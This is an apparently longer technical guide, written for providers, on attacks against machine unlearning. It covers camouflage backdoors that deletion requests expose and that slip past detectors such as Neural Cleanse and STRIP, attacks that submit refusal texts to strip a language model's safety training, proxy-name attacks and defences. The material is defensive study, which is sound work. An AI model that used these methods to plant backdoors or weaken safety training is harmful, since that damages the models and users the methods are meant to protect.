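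The attacker asks the provider to delete the 50 camouflage photos, and the provider retrains the model. Every remaining photo with a sticker has the tag "bicycle", so a sticker now adds 8 to the bicycle score. The model therefore tags a photo of a dog with a sticker as "bicycle", because the bicycle score is 8 and the dog score is 5. Photos without stickers get the same tags as before.

These scores are invented, and equal numbers of poisoned and camouflage photos will not always be enough. In published experiments, the ratio of camouflage to poisoned records ranged from 1:5 to 5:1.

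### Camouflage attacks from 2022 to 2026

Di, Douglas and colleagues introduced the idea in *Hidden Poison* (2022). To make the records, their attacker needed full access to the target model, which an ordinary user of a hosted service doesn't have. Zhang, Sun and colleagues also used deletion to expose a planted backdoor in *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023). Later work has mostly reduced what the attacker needs to know or control.

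Huang, Mao and Zhong (2024), in *UBA-Inf*, assumed a hosted service where any user can add and delete data. Their attacker prepares the camouflage using a public image model as a surrogate and never sees the target's weights. They tested the attack on CIFAR-10, handwritten digits, traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, with a small visible patch as the trigger, the target model gave the attacker's chosen label to about 20% of images with the patch before the deletion and 100% after full retraining. Its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 93%.

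Splitting the data into shards, as the invented photo service does, gave uneven protection. The visible-patch attack still succeeded almost every time with three or five shards. For two triggers that keep the poisoned images' labels correct, success rates on handwritten digits fell from over 99% after full retraining to 74% and 65% with three shards, and to 54% and 35% with five. The photo service's 20 shards might weaken such attacks further, but the study didn't test that many.

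Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos (2025), in *ReVeil*, showed that the attacker can manage without a surrogate. Their camouflage records are poisoned images with a little random noise and the correct label. They tested four triggers on four datasets and restored the backdoor by exact unlearning:

| Dataset | Without camouflage | With camouflage | After deleting the camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.1% | 17.9% | 99.3% |
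| Traffic signs | 97.6% | 6.6% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 95.7% | 9.2% | 93.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 96.0% | 11.6% | 95.2% |

The attack in *ReVeil* is simple but needs many records. It used five camouflage records for each poisoned one, and the poisoned records alone amounted to between 1% and 10% of the clean data. In total, the attacker's records made up about 6% of the training set for the easiest trigger and 38% for the hardest. *UBA-Inf* needed only 400 poisoned and 200 camouflage images on CIFAR-10, a little over 1% of the training set. A cap on each person's uploads would therefore hinder the *ReVeil* attack much more than the *UBA-Inf* one.

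*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) describes a different attack, UNCLEAN. The attacker poisons about 5% of the training data with a signal too weak to work alone, spread over several classes, and then requests the deletion of the clean versions of the poisoned images. Unlearning them strengthens the signal. The researchers tested the attack on four datasets with five approximate unlearning methods.

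The images in an UNCLEAN request need not come from the training set, so matching requests to stored records would stop the original attack. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) retested the attack on CIFAR-10 using only records from the training set, in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*. Its success rate still rose from 21% to 39% after unlearning by gradient ascent, and from 16% to 77% after sharded retraining, so record matching alone is not a reliable defence.

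Zhao and colleagues also designed an attack, published in July 2026, that would pass both kinds of check. Every planted image has its correct label, and the attacker deletes only images that they uploaded and the provider trained on. Poisoned images made up 1% of the training data, and camouflage images made up another 3%. The attacker then deleted 250 images from CIFAR-10, or 150 from ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes.

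| Dataset and deletion method | Attack success before | Attack success after | Ordinary accuracy before | Ordinary accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sharded retraining | 8.9% | 89.0% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10, gradient ascent | 12.7% | 87.9% | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| ImageNet-10, sharded retraining | 10.7% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.1% |
| ImageNet-10, gradient ascent | 14.4% | 82.1% | 83.2% | 76.5% |

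The gradient-ascent attack on CIFAR-10 lowered ordinary accuracy by ten points, so a basic release test should block the update. Most of that drop came from the unlearning method rather than the attack, since unlearning random clean images from a clean model in the same way lowered accuracy by seven points. Sharded retraining barely changed accuracy, so the same test would miss a backdoor exposed that way.

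The results for sharded retraining on CIFAR-10 are hard to explain. The attacker planted about 1,500 camouflage images and deleted 250, leaving about 1,250. In a separate test, the trigger worked only 22% of the time on a model trained with about 1,000 camouflage images. Correct retraining with 1,250 should therefore have kept the backdoor mostly hidden, yet the reported success rate is 89%. Gradient ascent could produce such a jump because it can push the model well past where retraining would leave it. The sharded retraining result needs independent replication.

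These attacks all target image classifiers trained on one provider's servers. *Badfu* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extended camouflage to federated learning, where several organisations train on their own data and send model updates to a central server. One malicious participant of five poisoned less than 2% of the combined data. For language models, *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes a related attack in which the forget set includes records containing a trigger. The model then passes standard tests of forgetting, but the trigger brings back the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

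### Detectors that look for a working backdoor

Three common detectors look for different signs of a backdoor:

- Neural Cleanse finds the smallest change that makes the model give each label to any image. If one label needs an unusually small change, the model may have a backdoor.
- STRIP blends an image with others and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously steady.
- Beatrix looks for unusual patterns in the network's internal activity.

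Alam and colleagues ran all three detectors before any deletion. With a simple patch as the trigger, all three detected the backdoor on every dataset when there was one camouflage image per poisoned image, but missed it when there were five. Some misses were narrow. On CIFAR-10 with four camouflage images per poisoned image, for example, Beatrix scored the model 7.0, just below its alarm level of 7.4. A provider could lower the alarm level, but more harmless models would then set it off.

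Neural Cleanse flagged two of the 25 combinations of poisoned and camouflage images that Huang and colleagues tried. It usually missed backdoors that worked less than 30% of the time. Arazzi and colleagues tested the UNCLEAN attack against Neural Cleanse, Cognitive Distillation and I-BAU, and concluded that existing defences struggle to detect it.

The detectors look for a working backdoor, and camouflage stops it from working, so a miss doesn't necessarily mean they are faulty. They may do better after the deletion, when the backdoor is active.

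### Harmful choices from ordinary records

An attacker can also do harm without planting anything, by choosing which ordinary records to delete. The badly chosen sets in *Unlearn and Burn* show that such harm can even happen by chance. *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, uses deletion requests to create a backdoor. One version of the attack needs no poisoned training data, but the attacker must be able to query the model.

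Screening uploads for poison won't catch these attacks. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) describes an attack that uses images that are unusually informative but contain no poison. On CIFAR-10, none of the tested tools for finding poisoned records detected them.

An ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the damage from deletions. *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* studies image classifiers trained to resist deliberately altered inputs. Removing a random 2% to 10% of the training images reduced that resistance.

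In *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attacked a model's confidence while trying to leave its predicted labels unchanged. The attacker selects real training records whose deletion makes the model too confident about some images and not confident enough about others. They measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model is 90% confident about each of 100 photos but gets only 70 right, the gap is 0.2.

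| Dataset | Before deletion | After random deletions | After chosen deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.338 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.204 | 0.209 | 0.431 |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.139 | 0.191 | 0.353 |

These results are for gradient-based unlearning, but deleting the chosen records by other methods, including sharded retraining, also disrupted the model's confidence. Two existing defences, both forms of training against manipulated data, failed to stop the attack. Standard methods for correcting a model's confidence reduced the damage in most cases but didn't remove it.

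A hospital that sends only low-confidence scans to a specialist could miss serious cases after such an attack, even though the model's labels are as accurate as before. The provider can detect some of these attacks by measuring calibration error before and after each batch of deletions, but an average over the whole test set might not reveal the effect on a small group of targeted images.

### Harm from the order of deletions

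The order of deletion requests can also matter. *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting* covers an attacker who submits every request at once and one who submits them in sequence. It treats the sequence as a control problem in which each request changes the model that the next one acts on.

The delivery-time model gives a simple example. It multiplies distance by w, which is now 2, and the provider unlearns by gradient ascent at a learning rate of 0.1. Parcel A went 100 kilometres in three days, and parcel B went 200 kilometres in two days. The two possible orders give different results:

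A, then B: w goes from 2 to 1.9, then to 2.26

B, then A: w goes from 2 to 2.4, then to 2.34

With exact unlearning, the order of deletions doesn't affect the final training set, but an attacker can still study each released model before choosing what to delete next. Combining many users' requests into one scheduled update gives the attacker fewer chances to do this and makes it harder to tell what each request changed.

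### Deleting copies of somebody else's data

*Data Duplication* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the provider's ability to prove that it deleted something. The attacker copies another person's training records, uploads the copies and later asks for their removal. The provider removes the copies and retrains correctly, but the originals are still in the training set. If the attacker then tests the model, it will probably still behave as if it had trained on the deleted copies, and the attacker can accuse the provider of ignoring the request.

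Deduplication stops exact copies. To get past it, Ye and colleagues made images that look different from the originals but produce similar features inside a neural network. They also found that unlearning duplicates can severely damage a model in some settings, particularly when the copied data contains features the model depends on.

The photo service can answer the accusation if its records show that it removed the attacker's copies. It should promise to delete particular records, but not that the model will stop recognising anything similar. It also has to avoid revealing whose similar photos remain.

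An honest person may have the same complaint. Someone who deletes a photo of themselves may not know that a friend uploaded another copy. The provider should therefore let people report copies in other accounts and have a reviewer decide whether their claim covers those copies too.

### Scanning again after each batch of deletions

The provider should repeat its backdoor scan on every updated model before release, because a scan run before a deletion tests a different model. The detectors in *ReVeil* caught the simplest backdoor when there was little camouflage and the backdoor worked about half the time or more, so they may well catch it after the camouflage is deleted. Alam and colleagues didn't test that.

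When Zhao and colleagues tested the activated model after unlearning by gradient ascent, STRIP couldn't reliably separate triggered images from clean ones on either dataset. They also tried fine-pruning, which removes parts of the network that clean images rarely use, but it weakened the backdoor only when they removed so much that ordinary accuracy fell sharply. A provider should therefore use several kinds of scan and shouldn't treat a pass as proof that a model is clean.

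An attacker could also delete the camouflage a little at a time. In *ReVeil*'s CIFAR-10 tests, the patch trigger worked 18% of the time with five camouflage images per poisoned image, and 63% of the time with one. Slow deletion would raise the scan's score gradually, so the provider should compare each new model with an old baseline as well as with last week's model.

Monthly backdoor scans wouldn't be enough for a service that updates weekly. *Injection, Attack and Erasure*, by Song, Zhao and colleagues, describes revocable backdoors, which the attacker later removes through unlearning. A backdoor that was active for a week might be gone by the next scan.

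Scanning can cause delays for honest users. If the service updates its model every week and the scan wrongly flags 2% of clean models, it will hold up about one harmless update a year, along with all the deletions in that batch. The provider needs time to investigate before the legal deadline for those deletions.

Testing the deleted photos could take less work. Alam and colleagues suggest examining the records in a request together with the model's outputs, but they didn't try it. In the sticker example, the provider could run the old and new models on the 50 deleted photos before erasing them. The old model tags them correctly, while the new one calls nearly all of them bicycles. Ordinary deletions may also cause mistakes, but those should be spread over many tags. This test might miss camouflage that doesn't activate the trigger, and nobody appears to have measured how often it would raise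 a false alarm.

### Removing everything from the same contributor

If the provider removes all 100 of the attacker's photos from the training data, it removes the poison along with the camouflage, and only clean records remain. It can leave the other photos in the person's account as long as it doesn't train on them.

Removing all of a contributor's photos from training whenever they ask to delete one would lose a lot of data. Suppose the larger photo service's 10,000 monthly requests each came from a different contributor, with an average of 100 photos each. The service would lose a million training photos in a month, a fifth of the total. If someone asked to remove one embarrassing picture, the rest of their photos would no longer help to improve the tags, which could make the service worse for groups with few contributors.

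An attacker who submits the poison and the camouflage from separate accounts can defeat the rule, so the provider has to treat linked accounts as one contributor. It will sometimes link accounts that belong to different people, such as relatives who share a computer.

In federated learning, a request to remove a participant's whole contribution can itself be an attack. Ye and colleagues describe a participant who returns the server's model unchanged in every round instead of training it, then asks the server to remove those updates. A method that tries to erase them may erase much of what the shared model learned from everyone. The photo service avoids this problem because its contributors supply photos and it retrains on the ones that remain.

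Removing a whole contribution makes most sense after a scan has found a backdoor. Finding only some of the poison may not be enough, because full retraining restores the backdoor if undiscovered poisoned records stay in the training set (Schoepf, 2024, *Potion*). In Schoepf's tests, retraining removed the effect of only 41% of the poison on average, compared with 94% for a method designed to work from an incomplete list of poisoned records. A provider that knows who uploaded each record can widen the search to everything from that person and any linked accounts. It can still delete the camouflage as requested, so the response doesn't deny anyone's deletion right. No published study appears to have measured how well this works against camouflage.

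### Watching upload and deletion patterns

A group of accounts deserves a closer look if they all upload photos in the same week and then delete only some of them just after a model release. So does an account whose deleted photos all contain the same odd object. But a malicious deletion may look ordinary. Zhao and colleagues' attacker deleted 250 of about 2,000 planted images, and could have divided the images between accounts.

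Honest users also delete in patterns. After a divorce, someone may remove every photo of a former partner in one evening and keep the rest. Automatically refusing such requests would be cruel and legally risky. The provider can use suspicious patterns to decide which batches need extra scans, while still carrying out the deletions on time. It should also limit how long it keeps deletion histories, since they can reveal private events.

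Zhang and colleagues proposed two more direct checks on deletion requests, one based on the model's uncertainty and one on how similar the submodels are. Neither uses account behaviour. Nobody appears to have published a false positive rate for pattern checks on real deletion requests, so a provider would have to measure it on its own users before relying on pattern checks.

### Replacing deleted records with similar ones

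*How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak, 2025) proposes a repair called healing. The provider keeps some real records in reserve, out of training. After the model unlearns a deleted record, the provider trains it on a similar one from this reserve, usually together with the remaining data.

The researchers deleted 25 images from one class and held 30% of the data in reserve. On CIFAR-10, one approximate method cut accuracy from 91.5% to 66.8%, and another cut it to 80.3%. Three passes of further training brought both back above 91%, slightly better than retraining from scratch without the 25 images.

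The spare images account for only part of the improvement. Training on the remaining data alone gave the best final result in two of the six main comparisons and came close in others. In a harder test on handwritten digits, the researchers deleted images chosen because the model's outputs on them were poor, and accuracy fell to 11.7%. Five passes with carefully matched replacements raised it to 87.7%, but random replacements reached 92.7%. Retraining from scratch gave 98.7%.

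Holding back 30% of the data is hard to justify for such a small advantage, since every customer gets a model trained on fewer examples. A close replacement may also restore some of what the person asked the provider to remove. Jasiorski and colleagues acknowledge this conflict.

They didn't test healing on backdoors, and there is little reason to expect it to remove one. In the sticker example, the remaining data still includes the 50 poisoned photos, so further training on it could strengthen the backdoor. Healing is better suited to repairing a drop in accuracy. A provider that uses it should scan for backdoors again afterwards.

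## Handling requests that a language model forget a person, text or topic

Before a provider can run an unlearning algorithm to make a model forget a person, it has to decide which text to unlearn. Suppose a dentist asks the provider of a chat assistant to make its shared model forget her. She never uploaded anything to the service, but her name appears in a newspaper story about a malpractice claim, in hundreds of patients' reviews and in a directory that dozens of websites copied. No single record number identifies all of this text, and many of the documents are mainly about other people.

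*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) separates requests to forget particular passages from requests to forget an entity, such as a person. A publisher who wants a novel removed can identify the text, and the provider can search for stored copies. For an entity, someone has to assemble a forget set from related material. The survey considers this much harder, because facts about one entity are tied to facts about others. A topic has even vaguer limits, and often no single person has a claim to its removal, so the provider can treat such a request as a policy question.

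Requests about people are common enough to plan for. In *EDPB identifies challenges hindering the full implementation of the right to erasure* (2026), the European Data Protection Board called erasure one of the most frequently exercised rights under the GDPR. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains how people can ask the company to keep certain information about them out of ChatGPT's responses, for instance because it is inaccurate or excessive. OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* refers to removing personal data "from model outputs". Both documents describe changing the model's answers, which a provider can do with or without changing the weights.

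### Requests that don't match what the model learned

Someone who asks to be forgotten can list what they want removed, but they can't see what the model learned about them. As *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) points out, existing unlearning methods start from a precisely defined set of data to forget and don't identify which personal data a model has memorised.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, tested what happens when the facts named in a request don't match the facts the model learned. They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and chose 20 authors for the model to forget. For each one, they trained Llama-2-7B on ten facts and kept five others out of training. One request named five of the ten learned facts, and a second named the same five plus the five the model had never seen. The table shows the average probability the model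 gave the correct answers before unlearning and after 60 steps of gradient ascent.

| Facts | Before | After the incomplete request | After the request with unseen facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but not requested | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About the other 180 authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

After the incomplete request, the model forgot the omitted facts only about as much as it forgot facts about unrelated authors. Forgetting didn't spread from one fact about a person to another, so a detail the dentist leaves out will probably survive. Adding unseen facts barely helped the model forget the learned ones, but it did much more damage to everything else.

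The gradients explain the difference. One step of gradient ascent on a forget set F changes the loss on other data D by roughly

change in loss on D ≈ η⟨g_F, g_D⟩

where η is the learning rate, and g_F and g_D are the gradients on the two sets. The inner product ⟨g_F, g_D⟩ is large when both gradients are large and point in similar directions. For the learned facts, the gradient overlapped little with the gradient on the other authors. For the unseen facts, there was nothing specific to undo, and the overlap was far greater. The parcel that was never in the training data damaged the delivery-time model in a similar way.

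People who fill in a form listing everything they want forgotten may, by mistake, leave out things the model has learned and include things it hasn't. A dentist, for example, might not think of a malpractice story, and might add a home address that the model never learned.

### Requests built from refusals

An attacker who writes the forget set can do more harm than someone who makes a mistake. Safety training teaches a language model to decline dangerous requests, usually in a few stock phrases. *Refusal Is Not an Option* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies deletion requests that contain these refusals and go to a provider that unlearns whatever text its users submit. The study used about 500 refusals for each of two small open models, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights and Phi-3 with 3.8 billion.

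The updated models then received two sets of harmful instructions, one of 300 and one of 4,948. The harmfulness score is the percentage of answers that a separate safety model classified as unsafe. The table shows the results for Llama.

| Unlearning method | Harmfulness, smaller set | Harmfulness, larger set | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 2.8 | 55.3 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 61.3 | 56.8 | 54.6 |
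| Negative preference optimisation | 67.0 | 52.6 | 53.9 |
| Task vector | 32.0 | 14.5 | 55.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 42.7 | 45.1 | 54.8 |

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the unwanted text less likely than it was under the original model. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model on the unwanted text, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Llama's harmfulness score rose 11-fold on average across the four methods and both sets of instructions. Its general ability hardly changed, so the damaged model would have passed an ordinary accuracy test.

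Phi's score reached 77 on both sets. But after gradient ascent, Phi mostly answered harmful instructions by repeating a word over and over, and the safety model still classified these answers as unsafe. The researchers left those scores out of their comparisons.

GPT-4o's score rose from 7.7 to as much as 17.0, or 2.21 times its starting value. The test used OpenAI's preference-tuning service to imitate unlearning, so it is better evidence about training uploads than about deletion forms. OpenAI's checks rejected three known kinds of harmful training file that the researchers submitted for comparison, but accepted the files built around refusals. Song and colleagues think safeguards on the model's answers and limits on the training settings kept the increase smaller than in the open models.

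Combining many people's requests in one update gave little protection. When the researchers mixed ten harmless texts with each refusal, harmfulness still rose 6.2-fold on average. A request with only 50 refusals raised it about fivefold. Like the malicious ratings, the refusals probably all push the weights in the same direction.

A provider might accept removal requests only for text that contains personal information, false news or copyrighted work. Song and colleagues built classifiers to check for each of these, but at least 96% of disguised texts passed, and the resulting requests still weakened both models' refusals. A text that contains removable material may also contain something else.

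A classifier trained to recognise refusals worked better. It caught 92.7% of the malicious texts on average, including all of the undisguised refusals and 84.7% of the hardest disguised set. But that set had about 500 texts, so nearly 80 would get through, and 50 were enough to do damage in the earlier test. The provider can reduce this risk by rejecting a whole submission when the classifier flags several of its texts, although an attacker could divide the texts between accounts. The researchers didn't report how many honest requests the classifier would stop. It might, for example, stop a complaint that quotes a company's letter saying it "can't assist".

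Checking the submitted text against stored records should also stop most of these requests, because users have no claim to the provider's own safety-training examples.

### Reasoning that supports a wrong answer

Record matching wouldn't stop every attack by Chen and colleagues on models that write out their reasoning, because some of the requests contain only unaltered training records. They tested three models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. In the main experiment, the model classified film reviews as positive or negative. An attack counted as successful only if the answer was wrong and another model rated the written reasoning as consistent with that answer.

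When the request contained 5% of the training data, attacks using records with carefully chosen extra tokens succeeded about three times as often as attacks using the same records with random extra tokens. Chosen sets of unaltered records also worked better than randomly selected ones. Attacks prepared on one model usually worked on another.

A second version left the answers correct but damaged the reasoning. The overlap between the model's reasoning and the reference text fell by 40% when the request covered 2% of the data, and by 70% when it covered 10%. A test that checks only final answers would miss this damage, and the first version could mislead a reviewer who relies on the written reasoning. A request to forget 5% of a shared model's training data would be conspicuous, but 5% of a customer's file of 1,000 examples would be only 50 records.

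### Building a forget set from a name

The provider can avoid submitted text by asking only for a name and, if several people share it, a short description. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *From Anchors to Supervision* because uploading sensitive text creates another chance for it to leak. The provider also can't easily check whether the text covers somebody else's data or hides an attack, while a name is much simpler to check.

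Their method, MAGE, builds the forget set from the model's own answers:

1. It asks the model about the person ten times and keeps the names, works and events that recur in at least two or three answers.
2. It asks about each of these in connection with the person, which brings up further associations, and records how often they occur together.
3. It turns the stronger associations into questions whose answer is the person's name, and uses these as the forget set.
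4. It writes other questions about related people and things, which the provider can use to preserve that knowledge during unlearning.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested MAGE on eight famous people with Llama-2-7B. Before unlearning, the model's answers about them recovered 68% of the reference text. NPO reduced this to 33% with MAGE's forget sets, and to 37% with forget sets that another method had built from Wikipedia. But the score for closely related knowledge fell from 69% to 40%, and the score on a general trivia test fell from 0.41 to 0.17. The researchers describe overall usefulness as preserved, which is hard to accept for the NPO version. Gradient ascent lowered the trivia score less, to 0.30, but the model still recovered 54% of the reference text.

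MAGE also misses some facts, such as the gender of TOFU's invented authors and their parents' occupations, because it looks for names and events. Facts that it misses will probably survive unlearning, as Kim and colleagues' results show. MAGE took about 88 rounds of questions for each famous person and about 14 for each invented author, which is up to roughly 880 and 140 queries at a maximum of ten per round.

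Kim and colleagues developed a similar method, CONFS, which splits the model's answers into single facts, asks follow-up questions, and drops any fact that the model tends to contradict when asked again. On TOFU, 54% of the facts in the forget sets that CONFS produced were still outside the material that the model had trained on, compared with 91% when a model simply listed questions and answers about each author. Unlearning raised the loss on the other authors by 0.11 with CONFS and by 3.53 with the simple list. CONFS handles separate facts about people and things, but Kim and colleagues say that long narratives and procedures may need another approach.

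In tests with MAGE, results barely changed whether none or all of the questions in the forget set had correct answers. This is consistent with the finding that unseen facts cause damage, because a model may consistently repeat a false statement and never have learned a true one. The provider should therefore include the false claims that the model keeps making about the dentist, which she is likely to object to most.

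Both methods produce a file of what the model can generate about a person. The provider has to protect that file and should delete it when it no longer needs it.

### Damage to names that nobody requested

A form that accepts only names stops users from submitting refusals, but an attacker can still choose which names to submit. A language model represents each name as a long list of numbers, called a vector, at every layer. It must represent far more things than it has independent directions, so some vectors point in similar directions. Making the model forget one name can therefore change its answers about another.

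A small example with invented numbers shows how. Let each name have a list h of two numbers, and let the score w · h measure how well the model can answer questions about it. The weights w are (5, 5):

| Name | h | Score before | Score after forgetting A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 5 | 0 |
| B | (0.9, 0.44) | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| C | (0, 1) | 5 | 5 |

To forget A, the provider changes w to (0, 5). C is unaffected, but B loses two-thirds of its score because its list points in almost the same direction as A's.

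*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can damage a model's knowledge of a target even when they can't request its removal. In this proxy attack, the attacker requests the removal of other entities, called proxies, whose representations overlap with the target's. The provider carries out the request correctly, and testing the requested names reveals no problem.

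The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with gradient ascent and NPO. The targets were medical terms, demographic groups, and general subjects such as countries and companies. The attacker could request that the model forget any of 100,000 entities taken from Wikidata, a public database. Another model scored the answers about each entity from 0 to 1.

The average score for targets that nobody had named fell by 0.331, while the score for unrelated entities fell by 0.082. Random requests of the same size lowered the target score by only 0.052. The researchers matched the number of names but didn't check that the model forgot the random names equally well, so part of the gap may have another cause. The effect was stronger on Llama, where target scores fell by 0.33 to 0.57, than on Qwen, where they fell by 0.15 to 0.36.

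Many of the damaged answers were fluent. After one attack, Llama described Australia as a 2008 science fiction film and a child as a web programming framework. A person reviewing the request would have had little warning, because the names of targets and proxies had almost no overlap in spelling, averaging 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and were only moderately similar in meaning, at 0.66.

An attacker who can't read the model's weights can look for overlaps in a related public model. With a 3-billion-weight Qwen model as the surrogate, target scores on the 7-billion-weight model fell by 0.09 to 0.17, compared with 0.15 to 0.36 with full access. A 14-billion-weight surrogate sometimes did slightly better than full access. Both surrogates came from the same family as the target, so the results don't show how well the attack would work on a private model with no related public model.

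The attack also works only if the provider will forget almost anything on request. A person exercising a privacy right can normally ask only about themselves, so identity checks would leave most attackers with very few names to choose from, and companies, films and places have no such right. Some risk remains, because a single proxy lowered the average target score for demographic groups on Llama by 0.117, and an honest request could happen to involve a name that overlaps with something important.

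### Finding and repairing the damage

Li, Zhu and colleagues also propose a defence, Superposition-Aware Unlearning Protection (SAUP). The provider first lists the entities it wants to protect. When a request arrives, SAUP compares the model's internal representations of the requested names with those of the listed entities. Representations in language models tend to point in broadly the same direction, so SAUP removes this shared component before comparing them. It flags a protected entity if its similarity to a requested name is at least 0.9 in any layer.

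The provider then carries out the request with its usual unlearning method. Afterwards, SAUP trains the model further to restore the flagged entities, using the loss

L = λ_V L_V + λ_R L_R − λ_U L_U + λ_dec L_dec

Training reduces both L_V, the loss on the flagged entities, and L_R, the loss on unrelated ones. L_U, the loss on the requested entities, has a minus sign, so training keeps it high and the model goes on forgetting them. L_dec penalises overlap between the representations of flagged and requested entities, and the factors λ set the balance between the terms.

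These terms aren't enough alone, since a step that restores a flagged entity could also bring back a requested one. Let g_V and g_U be the gradients of L_V and L_U. SAUP replaces g_V with

g_V − max(0, ⟨g_V, g_U⟩ / ‖g_U‖²) g_U

This removes the part of the repair step that would also restore the requested entities. If the two gradients don't point in similar directions, g_V stays as it is.

The table gives average scores over the three kinds of target and both unlearning methods.

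| Model | Entities | Before | After unlearning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Targets nobody named | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Llama | Requested | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Qwen | Targets nobody named | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Qwen | Requested | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The repair restored most of the lost knowledge about the targets. On Llama, it also undid about two-fifths of the requested forgetting. The worst case was general subjects with NPO, where unlearning had lowered the score for requested entities from 0.83 to 0.29 and the repair raised it to 0.59, undoing more than half of the drop. On Qwen, the repair brought back very little, but unlearning hadn't removed much. A provider that uses SAUP has to test the requested names again after the repair. Otherwise it could tell someone that their information has been removed when much of it has returned.

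A simpler approach is to question the model about every protected entity after unlearning and repair whatever got worse. On Llama, this missed 25% to 35% of the entities SAUP had flagged when it used one type of question, and 5% to 18% when it used three. Some of the missed entities may be undamaged, because SAUP flags overlap rather than proven harm. Repairs based on these output tests also revived more of the knowledge the model had been asked to forget. For demographic groups, the entities it had been asked to forget ended at 0.63, compared with 0.46 after SAUP, and the repair targets recovered less.

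SAUP protects only what the provider lists. The provider of a medical assistant can list medical terms, but no provider can list every topic that the public might raise with a general assistant. Gentler unlearning doesn't solve the problem either. In a test with one to eight passes over the requested data, damage to the targets rose and fell with the forgetting that the provider wanted.

### Filtering instead of changing the weights

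A filter can stop the assistant from discussing the dentist without changing the model. *ICCU* (2026) describes a simple version, in which a language model receives a list of forgotten names with each question and decides whether the question refers to any of them. If it does, the assistant refuses. The filter has to cover every request accepted so far, so a service that adds 1,000 names a month will check each question against 12,000 names after a year.

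If the provider never unlearns anything, refusals and proxy names can't damage the weights, and the provider can reverse a mistake by removing a name from the filter list. But filters can block too much. The Independent reported that ChatGPT for a time could not write the name "David Mayer". Users suspected a privacy request, but OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Because many people share a name, a filter meant to block a dentist may also block an author or a footballer.

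A filter on names is also a poor way to correct a single fact. The privacy group noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whom ChatGPT had described inaccurately. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism*, OpenAI refused the request, saying it couldn't correct the error without filtering out everything about the person.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes GUARD-IT, a method between a filter and unlearning. It compares each question with a store of patterns derived from the forgotten data and, if it finds a match, redirects the model's internal activity while the model writes the answer. GUARD-IT handled ten deletion requests in a row, and the provider can inspect, adjust or reverse each one. But anyone who obtains the weights, or removes the store, gets the original model back.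 The store also needs protection, because it comes from the data that people wanted forgotten.

Changing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that the information is gone. *TULIP* (2026) criticises many common unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, because they can change a model's answers without removing the knowledge, which others may later recover. Unlearning can therefore offer less of an advantage over a filter than its name suggests.

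| Intake design | What the provider checks | Main risks | How to reverse a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| User supplies text | Every passage and the user's claim to it | Hidden refusals, omitted facts and facts the model never learned | Restore an earlier model |
| User supplies a name | Identity and the scope of the request | Facts the provider's questions miss, and damage to overlapping names | Restore an earlier model |
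| Filter replaces a weight change | Identity and the scope of the request | Blocked namesakes, and information that remains in the weights | Remove or narrow the filter |

For a hosted chat assistant, a name-only form with a filter is the safest starting point. The provider confirms who the dentist is, and a reviewer decides which information the request covers. The malpractice story may need separate treatment if the public has a legitimate interest in it. The filter can match her name together with her profession and town to avoid blocking answers about other people. The reviewer can also try questions that describe her without naming her.

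The provider can then consider whether to change the weights as well. Unlearning makes more sense if it plans to release the weights, since the release won't include a filter. For a novel or an article, the provider should ask the publisher to identify the work and then unlearn its own stored copy. It should tell the dentist whether it has changed the model or only blocked certain answers, because blocking leaves the information in the weights.

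## Choosing a deletion method and limiting its cost

Once the provider knows which stored records to remove, it must choose how to remove them from the model. A method that is cheap for one deletion may cost too much at 10,000 a month, and an attacker who can't corrupt the model may still be able to increase the provider's costs.

| Method | What the provider does | What an attacker can still do |
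|---|---|---|
| Wait for scheduled training | Deletes the record from storage and leaves the model alone until the next planned run | Extract the deleted data from the old model in the meantime, and choose what the next run lacks |
| Full retraining | Trains again from scratch without the record | Expose a planted backdoor, or force extra runs |
| Partial retraining | Retrains only the submodel that used the record | The same, and spread deletions over many submodels |
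| Approximate adjustment | Changes the existing weights | Damage the model through the choice of records |
| Certified adjustment | Changes the weights and limits the difference from retraining | Use up the permitted error and so force retraining |
| Removable part | Discards a component that holds one contributor's influence | Harm mainly the users of that component |

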